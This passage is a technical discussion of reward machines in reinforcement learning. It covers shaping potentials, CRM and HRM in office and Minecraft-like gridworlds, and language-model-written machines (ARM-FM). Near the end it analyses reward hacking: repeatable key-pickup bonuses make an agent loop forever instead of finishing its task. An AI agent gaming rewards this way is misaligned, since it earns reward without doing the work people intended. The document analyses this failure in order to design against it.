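The shaping rewards give the agent no net incentive to fetch the coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that they do, because waiting gives a reward of 0.1 after the coffee is picked up and only 0.09 before. But the step that picks up the coffee gives no reward, so the agent loses 0.09 on that step and gains 0.01 on every later one. The later gains are worth 0.01 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.09, which exactly offsets the loss.

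### Idling, breaking a decoration and delivering

An agent that wanders forever without touching anything collects 0.09 + 0.081 + 0.0729 + …, which sums to 0.9. If it breaks a decoration on its third step, it collects 0.09 + 0.081 + 0.81 × 0.9, which is also 0.9.

Now suppose it picks up the coffee on step 4 and delivers it on step 10. The three waiting steps before pickup contribute 0.244, the pickup 0, the five waiting steps with coffee 0.269 and the added reward on delivery 0.387. The sum must again be 0.9, because the potentials in between cancel and leave −Φ(u₀). The base reward for delivery adds another 0.387. The shaped returns are therefore 0.9 for idling, 0.9 for breaking a decoration and about 1.29 for delivering, which is the same ranking as under the base returns of 0, 0 and 0.39.

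Camacho and colleagues noticed that the agent is rewarded for stepping on a decoration, though they argue that it gets this reward only once, whereas it can keep accumulating reward by avoiding decorations. That is true, but the accumulated reward adds up to exactly the same amount. They also say that the larger reward for delivery ensures that the optimal policy still finishes quickly. However, breaking a decoration while holding coffee earns the same extra 1.0, so the increase cannot be what makes delivery attractive. The agent has reason to finish quickly because the base reward is discounted, as it was before the shaping.

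Because the terminal potential is 0 and the others are negative, the agent gets a positive shaping reward as soon as it reaches any terminal state, good or bad. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this unfortunate but explain that the theorem requires all terminal states to have the same potential. In the machine for the coffee task, that potential is 0, as Grześ's rule requires.

### The opposite sign

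With Φ = +v, every added reward changes sign. The reward is −0.09 or −0.1 for waiting, −0.9 or −1.0 for breaking a decoration, and 1 − 1 = 0 for delivery. Idling forever and breaking a decoration both total −0.9, and delivering on step 10 totals 0.387 − 0.9, or about −0.51. Each total is 0.9 below its base return, so the ranking is again the same.

This version looks more like an ordinary hint. The combined reward is 0 for the best transition the machine offers and negative for any other, so a failure gets a negative reward immediately. The values v are never lower than what the agent can earn, because the real office only restricts which events can happen at a given time. The positive potential therefore meets the condition that Grześ cites for R-max, but the negative potential does not.

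With either sign, the pickup itself earns no shaping reward. In the simplified problem the coffee is one action away, so v(u₀) = γv(u₁) and the two terms in F cancel. In the office the coffee may be many steps away. *RM-VLM* (2026), a method that builds reward machines from plain-language task descriptions, accounts for this by running value iteration with a smaller discount factor than the environment's, since one machine transition takes many ordinary steps.

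If each stage takes about five steps, for example, a suitable machine discount is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Then v(u₀) = 0.59 and v(u₁) = 1. With the positive sign, picking up the coffee adds 0.9 × 1 − 0.59 = 0.31. With the negative sign, it subtracts 0.31, so a designer who uses this correction should drop the minus sign. Both versions are safe as long as the shaping formula itself uses the environment's γ.

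### Learning from machine states the agent was not in

A learner can also use the machine without changing any reward. Suppose the agent walks into the office before it has the coffee. Ordinary Q-learning on product states updates one entry, for ⟨s, u₀⟩, and learns that this was not a good way to get coffee. A learner with access to the machine can also compute that the same step in u₁ would have completed the delivery and earned a reward of 1.

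Toro Icarte and colleagues call their method counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each step, it gives the learner one experience for every machine state, with the reward and next machine state that would have followed had the machine been in that state. By the time the agent first finds the coffee, it may already know part of the way to the office. CRM needs an off-policy learner, one that can learn from behaviour other than its current policy. Adding CRM to tabular Q-learning takes two lines of code.

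The extra experiences are accurate because the machine state does not affect how the agent moves through the office. Tabular Q-learning with CRM therefore still converges to an optimal policy, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. CRM also cannot change the objective, since it does not alter the base reward. This makes it the natural alternative to shaping, although a program can also use both by adding the appropriate F to each experience.

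CRM takes more computation. With ten tasks in a Minecraft-like gridworld, plain Q-learning took 1.3 minutes on average, Q-learning with shaping took 1.6 and CRM took 49.2. CRM also helps only if some step would have earned a reward in some machine state. In one task for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the only large reward comes at the last of five points along a track, so steps near the start would not earn a large reward in any machine state. Over 20 runs, CRM only sometimes produced a policy that reached the end in 120 steps.

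### Results in the gridworlds and the water world

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared plain Q-learning and CRM, each with and without shaping. In the office they used four tasks: deliver the coffee, deliver the mail, deliver both, and patrol four marked places, always without breaking a decoration. The learner switched to another task after each episode. They ran 60 independent trials and scored each policy by its average base reward per step, scaled so that an optimal policy scores 1.

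CRM quickly learned to solve all four tasks optimally, both with and without shaping, and far outperformed plain Q-learning. Shaping improved both learners but lowered the score of a third, hierarchical learner, and the researchers are not certain why. In 60 further runs on the coffee-and-mail task alone, CRM still did better than Q-learning, but by a smaller margin.

The Minecraft-like world has ten tasks. In one of them, making a bridge, the agent gets iron and wood in either order and then uses the factory. The experiment used ten random maps with six trials on each. The results followed the same pattern, but the gap between CRM and Q-learning was much larger. Toro Icarte and colleagues call Q-learning on its own hopeless here because rewards are so rare.

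Camacho and colleagues found much the same in 2019, with 30 runs per environment. They used Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which keeps a separate table for each machine state and is equivalent to CRM in the tabular case. Shaping clearly sped up QRM in both gridworlds.

The water world is a box of coloured balls that move at constant speed and bounce off the walls. The agent is also a ball and has to touch the others in a given order. Positions and speeds are continuous, so a neural network replaces the table. In 2019, shaping made no difference here, which Camacho and colleagues called counter-intuitive. In the later experiments, with ten tasks, ten maps and two trials per map, shaping lowered the results of every method.

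Toro Icarte and colleagues conclude that shaping helps in discrete environments but not in continuous ones. Their evidence for continuous environments is weaker. They ran only two trials per map, and they scored each run against the best run found because the optimal policy is unknown. They also list running times for shaped learners in HalfCheetah, although they define the method only for simple reward machines, and HalfCheetah's machine is not simple because its reward includes a penalty for force.

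### Why a safe potential can slow learning

The initial estimates may help explain this. In the gridworlds, every entry in the table started at 2, although a coffee delivery can earn at most 1. Wiewiora showed that, for a tabular learner, shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the initial values. The shaped learner in the coffee task was therefore equivalent to an unshaped one whose entries start at 1.1 before it picks up the coffee and 1.0 afterwards.

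The effect appears in the first updates. In this example, the agent has the coffee and is next to both the office and a decoration. The table gives its estimate for each action after trying it once, with γ = 0.9 and the learning rate of 0.5 from the experiments.

| Initial estimate | Potential | Deliver | Walk on | Break the decoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −v | 2.0 | 1.95 | 1.5 |
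| 2 | +v | 1.0 | 1.85 | 0.5 |
| 0 | none | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −v | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0 | +v | 0 | −0.05 | −0.5 |

Without shaping, the learner starts with an estimate of 2 for delivering the coffee. The first delivery lowers this to 1.5, so the learner now prefers to walk on. It has to try the alternatives many times before their estimates fall enough for it to go back to delivering. With Φ = −v, the estimate for delivery stays at 2. The positive sign would have made the first delivery look worse than it does without shaping, although that sign had looked more sensible.

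When the agent's value estimates start at 0, the negative sign leads it to spend early training on the wrong behaviour, although the optimal policy is unchanged. An agent that has broken a decoration but never delivered a coffee values breaking decorations at 0.5 and walking on at 0.05, so it will seek out decorations until its estimates for walking have risen high enough.

This may be part of what went wrong in the water world. Neural networks usually start with outputs near 0, and in two of the ten tasks the agent fails if it touches a ball of the wrong colour. With Φ = −v, the agent gets an immediate reward for failing. Repeating the experiment with the opposite sign would test this conjecture. The reward for failing cannot be the whole explanation, because the other eight tasks have no such failure. In those tasks, the small reward for waiting may lead the agent to repeat whatever it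 tried first. The network also has to pick out small differences on top of a large constant. A reward of 1 on the fortieth step is worth only 0.016 at the start, while the shaping adds 0.9 in the coffee task whatever the agent does.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows how much the initial estimates matter even when the potential is perfect. In a 25 by 25 grid, a Q-learner used the true optimal values as its potential, so the shaped reward was always 0 for the optimal action and negative for every other action. With initial estimates of 1 or −1, the learner had still not converged after 100,000 steps. If all estimates are too high, it has to try every action, perhaps several times, and if they are too low, it can stick with whichever poor action it tried first. Starting at 0, it learned quickly but took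 a long time to settle, and starting 0.01 away from 0 fixed that.

They propose shifting the potential by a constant in all non-terminal states, which has the same effect as changing the initial estimates. If ordinary steps have a base reward of 0, the shift is minus the initial estimate. In the coffee task with initial estimates of 2, the potential +v becomes v − 2, which is −1.1 before the agent has the coffee and −1.0 afterwards. These values are close to those of −v, but the state with coffee now has the higher potential. Picking up the coffee adds 0.2 to the reward, and the estimate for that action stays at 2 after the first try. With −v it falls to 1.9, below the 1.945 for waiting.

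The shift changes the reward for every step into a terminal state by the same large amount, so Müller and Kudenko warn that a learner may rush towards any ending or avoid all of them. They consider the shift less suitable for short episodes and for tasks where the difference between endings matters, as it does in coffee delivery among decorations.

### No guidance within a stage

Even with well-chosen initial values, a potential that depends only on the machine state does not guide the agent towards the coffee. It adds the same reward to every step before the pickup, whether the step leads towards the coffee or away from it.

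Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives*, tested a method related to automated shaping. Its potential, which they took from Lavaei and colleagues, depends on how many transitions remain before the accepting state. In a 6 by 6 grid with a single region to reach, the method did exactly as well as a reward given only for success, because the potential stays the same until the agent reaches the region. In a 25 by 25 grid with three regions to visit in order, the agent had learned nothing useful with either reward after 50,000 training epochs.

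Counting transitions can also mislead the agent. In another task, the agent could reach region D through A and B, or through C alone. The route through C had fewer transitions in the automaton, but walls made it much longer on the map. The count-based potential drew the agent towards C, while rewarding only success worked well. Balakrishnan and colleagues did better in all of these tasks with a potential that estimates the remaining distance through the regions still to visit.

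The comparison is not a clean test of safe potentials, because neither shaped reward, as defined, resets the potential to 0 when time runs out. Under the count-based reward, an agent that reaches C and then stops keeps half of the constant that scales the potential, so some of the pull towards C may come from a changed objective rather than slow learning. The distance-based reward has a similar flaw, since an agent that fails close to the goal gets more than one that fails far away. This is harmless where some policy always succeeds, but it could change the optimal policy where success is uncertain.

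### Distances as rewards

In *Numeric Reward Machines*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2024) put distances directly into the machine's rewards. Their agent visits one, two or three objects in order on a 41 by 41 grid without obstacles. One of their machines gives a fixed reward r for each step that brings the agent closer to its current target and R for arriving. Another gives a penalty equal to the current distance on every step. They generated ten maps for each of two layouts and ran each method six times per map. Both machines led to faster learning than CRM with automated shaping.

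Neither reward is potential-based, so the faster learning comes without a guarantee that the optimal policy is preserved. Suppose there are two suitable targets in opposite corners, so that every move brings the agent closer to one of them. An agent one step from a target can take R now, or step back and forth first and get r + γr + γ²R. The detour yields less if r < R(1 − γ), or r < 0.1 when R = 1 and γ = 0.9. With only one target, the step away earns nothing and the limit rises to about 0.21. Levina and colleagues chose r = 0.1, far below the limit for their R of 1,000, and the agent found shortest paths in all tasks.

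With the machine that penalises distance, the agent found the shortest path only when there was one object to visit. With two or three, it settled on worse policies until the researchers raised the final reward from 0 to 10,000 and 100,000. They leave the explanation to future work, but a short calculation suggests one. Suppose the second object is 20 steps from the first and γ = 0.9. If the agent stays near the first object forever, alternating between distances of 1 and 2, its total discounted penalty is about 15. If it touches the first object, the penalty switches to the distance from the second, and the discounted total for walking there is more than 100. An agent that maximises this reward therefore never touches the first object, so more training would not have helped.

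A designer can use the same distances safely by putting them into the potential, much as Ng and colleagues did in their flag task, and keeping a base reward for finishing. The potential Φ(s, u) is minus the number of steps left through all the remaining objects, and it is 0 at the end of the episode. Touching the first object then reduces the total by one, like any other step forward, and the agent gains nothing by hovering.

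## Subgoal bonuses that make an agent short-sighted

With a potential, a single policy learns the whole task. A designer can also use the machine to split the task into stages and train a separate policy for each one. Toro Icarte and colleagues call their version of this approach "hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines" (HRM). Each stage's policy receives a subtask bonus, a fixed reward for causing one particular machine transition, and a higher-level policy picks which one to run next. HRM often learns faster at first than CRM, which reuses every step for all machine states. But HRM can settle on a policy that falls short of the best base return, and further training does not help.

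### One sub-policy per machine transition

HRM builds on the options framework, which Sutton, Precup and Singh proposed in 1999. An option is a policy with rules for where it may start and when it stops. HRM creates one option for each pair of machine states (u, u_t) with an arrow from u to u_t. The option can start whenever the machine is in u and stops when the machine leaves u or the episode ends.

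For the task of delivering both coffee and mail, this gives nine options. Five change the machine state: get the coffee first, get the mail first, get the coffee after the mail, get the mail after the coffee, and go to the office. The other four leave it unchanged. In their experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues left out these four and any option that leads to a bad ending, such as a broken decoration.

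The sub-policy for an option that should move the machine from u to u_t learns from this reward:

- the machine's own reward plus a bonus r⁺, if the step moves the machine to u_t;
- the machine's own reward plus a penalty r⁻ (zero or negative), if the step moves it to some other new state;
- the machine's own reward alone, if the machine stays in u.

The higher policy learns from the machine's reward without bonuses or penalties. When an option stops after k steps, the learner updates the estimate for that option using the discounted rewards from those k steps plus γᵏ times the best estimate in the state where the option stopped. The higher policy's estimates therefore include rewards that come after each subgoal.

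The sub-policies' estimates leave out rewards that come after an option stops, because the learner treats the option's last step like the end of an episode. If the machine gives no reward along the way, the only reward left is the bonus, and discounting makes the bonus worth more the sooner it comes. The best sub-policy is then the one that reaches its subgoal as fast as possible, regardless of the state the agent ends up in.

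### Two coffee stations

Suppose an agent must pick up coffee at one of two stations and deliver it to an office. The near station is 3 steps from the agent and 12 steps from the office. The far station is 5 steps from the agent and 4 steps from the office. The base reward is 1 on the last step of the delivery, and γ = 0.9.

| | Near station | Far station |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in total | 15 | 9 |
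| Base return | 0.9¹⁴ = 0.229 | 0.9⁸ = 0.430 |
| Return for the coffee sub-policy, with r⁺ = 1 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9⁴ = 0.656 |

The far station is better under the base objective, but the coffee sub-policy learns to go to the near one. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out the same failure in their office grid, where HRM fetches coffee from the closest station and takes a longer route overall.

The higher policy cannot correct this because, until the agent has coffee, the only option available is "get coffee", which always leads to the near station. Learning that this option is worth just 0.229 doesn't help. The agent ends up with about 53% of the best base return.

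A smaller bonus does not help either. With r⁺ = 0.01, the near station is worth 0.0081 and the farther one 0.0066, so the sub-policy still goes to the near station. Any positive bonus gives the same result because it multiplies both values.

The result is different if a single policy learns the whole task and the designer adds a bonus b for picking up coffee. The agent can collect this bonus only once, because the machine cannot return to its first state. The near route is then worth 0.229 + 0.81b and the far route 0.430 + 0.656b. With b = 1, the near route is worth 1.039 and the far route 1.087, so the policy still goes to the far station. It switches to the near station only when b exceeds about 1.31.

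A single policy goes wrong here when the bonus outweighs the difference in base return, so the designer can fix the problem by reducing the bonus. HRM goes wrong because the coffee sub-policy's return leaves out the delivery. This distortion comes from decomposing the task and can happen without any bonus.

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, gives the example of a robot that has to leave a room by one of two doors and then reach a goal in the next room. Each move gives a reward of −1. The programmer defines one subtask for leaving the first room, which ends just beyond either door, and another for reaching the goal. The goal is 2 moves from the end point at the upper door and 6 from the one at the lower door.

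A robot needs 2 moves to leave a room through the lower door and 4 through the upper one, but its whole trip takes 8 moves through the lower door and 6 through the upper. The best sub-policy for leaving the room uses the lower door, which makes the whole trip longer. This happens even though the sub-policy correctly accounts for every cost in its own room and no reward has been added.

Dietterich calls such a result recursively optimal, meaning that each policy is the best for its own subtask given the policies below it in the hierarchy. A hierarchically optimal policy is the best that the hierarchy can express for the whole task. He settles for recursive optimality because it lets a program learn each subtask independently of where it will be used, and then reuse it elsewhere.

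Carelessly defined subtasks can trap the robot in an endless loop, which is worse than a detour. In the same maze, suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the second room counts as complete when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most places in the second room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot walks back out. The other sub-policy then brings it in again, and the cycle repeats.

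Dietterich usually adds a large penalty, such as −100, for ending a subtask anywhere other than its goal. The penalty r⁻ in HRM has the same purpose. Neither penalty helps in the coffee example, because both stations are correct places to finish the subtask.

### HRM in the office and on the running track

In the office gridworld, Toro Icarte and colleagues ran HRM with r⁺ = 1 and r⁻ = 0. It learned faster than CRM at first but levelled off below the optimal score, both with all four tasks and with the coffee-and-mail task alone. They saw much the same pattern in the Minecraft-like world and the water world. HRM also takes more computation than CRM because it updates an estimate for every machine transition instead of every machine state. On the ten Minecraft tasks, it ran for an average of 62.4 minutes, about 27% longer than CRM.

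Automated reward shaping made HRM worse, and the way options end may explain why. Suppose the program also adds the shaping rewards to what each sub-policy earns. With the potential Φ = −v from the coffee task, never fetching the coffee is then worth 0.9 to the coffee sub-policy, and fetching it on step N is worth

0.9 + 0.9ᴺ⁻¹ × (r⁺ − 0.9).

With r⁺ = 1, shaping cuts the incentive to fetch the coffee to a tenth, and with r⁺ below 0.9, the best sub-policy never fetches it. This happens because the option stops in a state with a potential of −1.0 and its learner ignores any later reward that would cancel that potential. Grześ described the same mistake for episodes. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that shaping could slightly improve HRM for some combinations of r⁺ and initial estimates, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

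The short-sightedness of HRM is easy to miss in an experiment that compares only hierarchical learners. In *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020) used a program to infer an automaton from sequences of events the agent had seen. Their hierarchical learners used one subtask per subgoal. The agents earned about as much as agents with a handcrafted automaton, which is good evidence that the program found a usable one. But the same hierarchical learner can take the same detour with both automata, so the comparison doesn't measure how far either agent is from the optimum.

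The experiments with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, compare HRM with a learner that looks ahead. Each subgoal is a point on a track, so a sub-policy has no choice about where to finish, but it can arrive at the wrong speed.

In one task, the robot runs back and forth between points A and B for 1,000 steps and earns a reward for each lap. By the end of learning, CRM completed about 9 laps on average over 20 runs and HRM about 6. CRM had learned to slow down before each point so that the robot could turn quickly. HRM drove the robot at full speed until it reached the point, so it kept going for a few steps before it could stop and turn.

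HRM collected about a third less reward than CRM, but it still did far better than the same basic learner that didn't use the machine's structure. That learner did no better than random behaviour even after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computing.

The ranking reversed on the one-way track, where the only large reward comes at the last of five points. HRM reached the end in under 90 steps, while CRM only sometimes reached it in 120. HRM's sub-policies earned a bonus at each point, so they could learn long before the robot first reached the end. Running past each point at full speed was also the right way to start the next stretch. Toro Icarte and colleagues designed this task to suit HRM, so the result shows that HRM can outperform CRM but is little evidence of how often it will.

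The two tasks differ in whether the fastest way to finish one stage leaves the agent well placed for the next. If a stage can end in only one environment state, and the only reward comes when the whole task succeeds, training the agent to finish that stage quickly, as HRM does, doesn't reduce the return. It can reduce the return when a stage can end in several states, some of which are better starting points for the rest of the task. These states may be different places, as with the coffee stations, or the same place at different speeds.

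A designer can sometimes remove the problem by changing the machine. If each coffee station has its own event and leads to its own machine state, HRM creates a separate option for each station. The higher policy can then compare 0.229 with 0.430 and choose the far station. This works for two stations, but it is awkward for the cheetah, whose speed can take any value.

### Counting what comes after the subgoal

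A more general remedy is to change the reward a sub-policy receives when it stops. *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* (Murphy, 2026) distinguishes a goal's segment value, which counts rewards only until the agent finishes the goal, from its continual value, which also includes the value of the best goal to pursue next. If two actions complete a goal with the same immediate reward, but one leaves the agent near other valuable goals and the other leaves it trapped, their segment values can be equal while their continual values differ.

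For the coffee sub-policy, the continual value replaces the bonus with γ times the value of standing at the station with coffee in hand. That value is 0.9¹¹ = 0.314 at the near station and 0.9³ = 0.729 at the far one. The return is now 0.81 × 0.9 × 0.314 = 0.229 for the near station and 0.656 × 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.430 for the far one. These equal the base returns, and the sub-policy goes to the far station because its return is higher.

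In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) use the term "exit reward" for the amount a subtask earns when it stops. They note that it can be the value of the task above, as with options, or zero, as in methods that train a policy to reach a given goal. HRM uses options but gives them a fixed bonus instead of the value of what follows.

In Dietterich's maze, exit rewards of −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one would make the robot choose correctly, but the programmer has to know these numbers. In 1995, Dean and Lin proposed starting with guesses, solving the subtasks, computing better values from the result and repeating. Their method converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but Dietterich warns that solving the subtasks repeatedly may take as long as solving the original problem as a whole. The sub-policies also become harder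 to reuse, since the best station for one office may be the wrong one for another.

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose subtasks in which the sub-policy earns the original reward on every step. When it stops, it also earns a stopping value, based on the estimated value of the state it has reached and usually raised by a bonus for reaching the subgoal. They include the bonus because without it the subtask would approximate the main task, and solving it would probably add nothing new.

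The size of the bonus also matters again. If the coffee sub-policy earns r⁺ on top of the value of what follows, its return is 0.229 + 0.81r⁺ for the near station and 0.430 + 0.656r⁺ for the far one, the same as for the single policy above. It therefore chooses the far station if r⁺ is below about 1.31. The value of 1 that Toro Icarte and colleagues used would have been small enough here, but not by much.

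### How large the bonus can be

Sutton and colleagues tested the effect of the bonus in a grid with two rooms joined by a single hallway cell. The agent starts in one room, and the goal in the other gives a reward of 1. Each step that ends in a region between the start and the hallway gives a reward of −1. With γ = 0.99, the best route goes around this region and has a return of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843. The subtask is to reach the hallway, and the bonus weight sets the value of stopping there.

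| Bonus weight | Learned sub-policy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Avoids the costly region; in the second room, heads more for the goal than for the hallway |
| 1 | Takes the roundabout route to the hallway |
| 10 | Falls between the roundabout and the shortest route |
| 100 | Takes the shortest route, through the costly region |

Discounting explains the change. When the bonus is 100 and about ten steps away, the agent gains about 0.9 by arriving one step earlier, almost as much as it loses by spending one step in the penalized region. With a bonus of 1, the gain is only 0.009.

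They then gave each sub-policy to a planner, a program that uses a learned model of the environment to compute the values of states. With a weight of 1, the planner found good values much faster than with single moves alone. A weight of 10 also worked well. A weight of 100 made planning slower than with single moves alone. A weight of 0.1 gave the fastest start but slowed the planner later.

These results support only part of the remedy. The estimated values for the main task were still zero everywhere when the sub-policies learned, and the first room had only one exit, so the experiment shows only that a sub-policy with a moderate bonus avoids penalties on the way to its subgoal. HRM can already do this, because its sub-policies receive the machine's reward on every step. HRM lacks the value of the state where a sub-policy stops. Testing whether adding it helps would require at least two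 exits that lead to different future rewards, and value estimates that reflect the difference.

A poor sub-policy also did less harm in this experiment than it would in HRM, because the planner could choose single moves as well as options. In the original comparison, between a weight of 1 and a shortest-path subtask, the planner always found the optimal policy eventually. HRM's higher policy can choose only options. Adding single moves would let it reach the far coffee station, but it would have to learn that route step by step, which the options were meant to avoid.

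Sutton and colleagues also compared several kinds of options in a grid with four rooms, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options with a weight of 1, followed by options that take the shortest path to a hallway. Planning with single moves alone started slowly but ended with slightly higher estimates than the other methods, though they caution that the difference may not be significant.

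Option-critic, one of the other methods, trains its options on the original reward without subgoals or bonuses. It found near-optimal routes from the start to the goal but rarely learned four distinct, useful options, and some options looked random in most of the grid. Sutton and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing bonus.

### Choosing the next subgoal

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach to the short-sightedness of HRM. It considers tasks such as collecting N boxes in any order, for which an ordinary reward machine needs 2ᴺ states, one for each set of boxes already collected. Its method, QCoRM, learns one low-level policy per subtask, such as finding a particular box. A higher policy chooses the order by estimating how many steps remain until the whole task is done. In an example with two boxes,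 it estimates 12 steps if the agent starts with box 1 and 10 if it starts with box 2, so it chooses box 2 first.

QCoRM also uses the length of the whole episode to shape the rewards of the low-level policies. In the coffee example, a reward for coffee that shrinks as the episode gets longer would favour the far station, whose route takes 9 steps instead of 15. Levina and colleagues state that the method preserves global optimality when the learner stores its values in a table.

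Even a hierarchy with good sub-policies can lose reward by sticking to a choice for too long. HRM's higher policy chooses a new option only when the current one ends. Suppose the agent is on its way to the coffee, slips on a wet floor and lands next to the mail. Fetching the mail first may now be better, but the agent continues to the coffee.

Liu and Jing measure this loss in a small grid where every step gives a reward of −1. A higher policy that must let each subtask run to its end, both while learning and while acting, has an expected return of −12. Letting the same policy choose again at every step raises its return to −11, and letting it also learn that way raises its return to −8. They prove that, in a two-level hierarchy, letting an optimal higher policy choose again at every step never lowers its return if the sub-policies stay the same. In the coffee task, choosing again would change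 nothing, because the only option before the pickup still leads to the near station.

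## Machines written by language models and added to the environment's reward

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote the machine and chose its rewards themselves. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) gives both jobs to a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model such as GPT-4o. The model reads a description of the task and writes the machine's states, its transitions and a fixed reward for each stage. The agent then trains on the sum of these rewards and the environment's own reward, so the rewards the language model chooses can change which policy is optimal.

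### How ARM-FM builds a machine

ARM-FM starts from a short text and an image of the environment. One model proposes a machine and a second model criticises it, for several rounds. The critic is instructed to look for missing penalties for losing progress and for rewards that allow reward hacking, which means collecting reward without doing the intended task. A person can take over from the critic in any round.

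The model also writes the labelling function as short Python functions, one for each event. For example, `has_key` checks whether the agent is carrying a key. The model then writes an instruction for each machine state, such as "Pick up a blue key". A language model converts each instruction into a list of numbers called an embedding, which the policy receives as its machine state. Similar instructions have similar embeddings, so a policy that has learned to fetch a red key can use the same skill when another machine requires a blue one.

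DoorKey is a task from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal square, where the environment gives a reward of 1. The generated machine adds the following rewards:

| Event | Machine reward |
|---|---|
| The agent picks up the key | 0.2 |
| The agent loses the key before opening the door | −0.2 |
| The agent opens the door | 0.3 |
| The agent reaches the goal | 1.0 |

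People corrected the machines in three of the seven environments or groups of tasks that Creus Castanyer and colleagues list. The first machine for UnlockPickup did not account for the agent dropping the key, and the first one for KeyCorridor gave too few rewards along the way. In Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, the first rewards led the robot to grasp an object without moving it to its destination, so a person rescaled them.

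### What the trained agents achieved

On MiniGrid, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained for 10 million steps with DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. They compared the agent that used the machine with plain DQN, DQN plus a curiosity bonus for surprising observations, and a language model that chose the actions itself. The agent with the machine got more reward than all three on DoorKey, at every grid size and on both fixed and random maps.

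They then tried three harder tasks. In BlockedUnlockPickup, the agent has to move a ball out of the way, fetch a key, open a door and pick up a box. UnlockToUnlock has two locked doors, with the second key behind the first door. In KeyCorridor, the key is hidden in one of several side rooms. The agent with the machine earned nearly the maximum reward on all three tasks, and the other methods made no progress.

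Craftium is a three-dimensional world similar to Minecraft. The agent has to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, and the environment rewards only the diamond. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, learned the whole sequence with the machine and made minimal progress without it.

In most of five Meta-World tasks, the robot arm succeeded more often with the machine than with only the environment's reward for success. In one of them, placing a puck on a shelf, it reached a high success rate only after careful tuning of the learner's settings.

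All of these results are averages over three training runs, and the paper plots them as curves without a table of final scores. The Meta-World success rates measure the base task directly. For MiniGrid, the paper mostly refers to "reward", but one graph plots the machine's reward and the success rate side by side for UnlockToUnlock. The machine's reward rises first, and the success rate climbs sharply once the agent has learned the whole sequence of stages. The machine therefore helped with the base objective on this task, but comparisons with agents that almost never succeed cannot show whether it changed the optimal policy.

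A further experiment separates the rewards from the state descriptions. XLand-MiniGrid generates large numbers of small tasks from combinations of rules and goals. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained one policy on 1, 3, 5 or 10 tasks at once and measured its average success rate:

| What the agent receives | Result as the number of tasks grows |
|---|---|
| Neither | Fails to learn the larger sets |
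| Descriptions only | Weak, and declines quickly |
| Machine rewards only | Learns several tasks but struggles |
| Both | Stays high, even with ten tasks |

The agent with rewards alone struggles because it cannot see the machine state on which its reward depends.

In another test, a policy trained on two tasks solved a third that combined familiar subgoals, without further training. The agent was no longer learning, so the machine's rewards had no effect, and the machine only supplied its next step.

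Various open models also wrote machines for 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks, and a language model judged the results. Larger models wrote correct machines and code more often. The judge's score is weak evidence of whether a machine distorts the original objective, since a machine can list the right stages in the right order and still give too much reward for one of them.

### Bonuses the agent can collect repeatedly

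Most of the generated rewards are subtask bonuses. The most serious danger is a bonus that the agent can earn again and again. Suppose a machine gives 0.05 whenever the agent picks up a key and deducts nothing when the agent drops it. With γ = 0.99, an agent that picks up the key every 4 steps forever has a return of

0.05 × (1 + 0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + …) = 0.05 / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 1.27.

An agent that picks up the key once and finishes the task 10 steps later, for a reward of 1, gets a combined return of 0.05 + 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.95. The optimal policy for the combined reward therefore never finishes the task, so its base return is 0 instead of about 0.90.

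A bonus b that the agent can collect every L steps is worth b / (1 − γᴸ). In this example, repeating the loop is worth more than finishing when b exceeds about 0.037. With γ = 0.999, this threshold drops to about 0.004, because later bonuses count for almost as much as early ones. Checking only that the bonus is small compared with the final reward therefore does not rule out the loop.

A time limit can make the problem harder to notice. If episodes last 200 steps and the agent can see the clock, its best strategy is to keep collecting the key bonus until just before the end and then finish the task, for a total of about 1.22. The success rate is still 100%, but the discounted base return is only about 0.14.

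One remedy is to deduct 0.05 when the agent drops the key. If the agent drops it two steps after each pickup, discounting still leaves the loop with a return of about 0.025, but the agent gets more by picking up the key once and keeping it.

Another remedy is a machine that only moves forward. The first pickup takes it from u₀ to u₁, and no transition leads back, so the agent can earn the bonus only once per episode. But the machine no longer records whether the agent still has the key. If the agent drops the key, the state description is still an instruction to open the door. The first UnlockPickup machine had this kind of gap, and a person corrected it by adding a transition for losing the key.

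### Bonuses the agent can collect once

A forward-only machine can still change the optimal policy. The size of the effect depends on whether every successful route passes the milestone.

If every route reaches the milestone, the bonus affects only the timing. The bonus is worth more the sooner the agent reaches the milestone, so the agent may accept a later finish to get there sooner. When γ is close to 1 and the final reward is 1, reaching the milestone one step sooner is worth roughly as much as finishing b steps sooner. With b = 0.05, the agent would finish a step later only if that brought it to the key about 20 steps sooner. The two coffee stations are an example of this trade, and a single policy chose the wrong station there only when the bonus exceeded about 1.31. If the map has only one key and one way to reach it, the agent can't make this trade, so the bonus is harmless.

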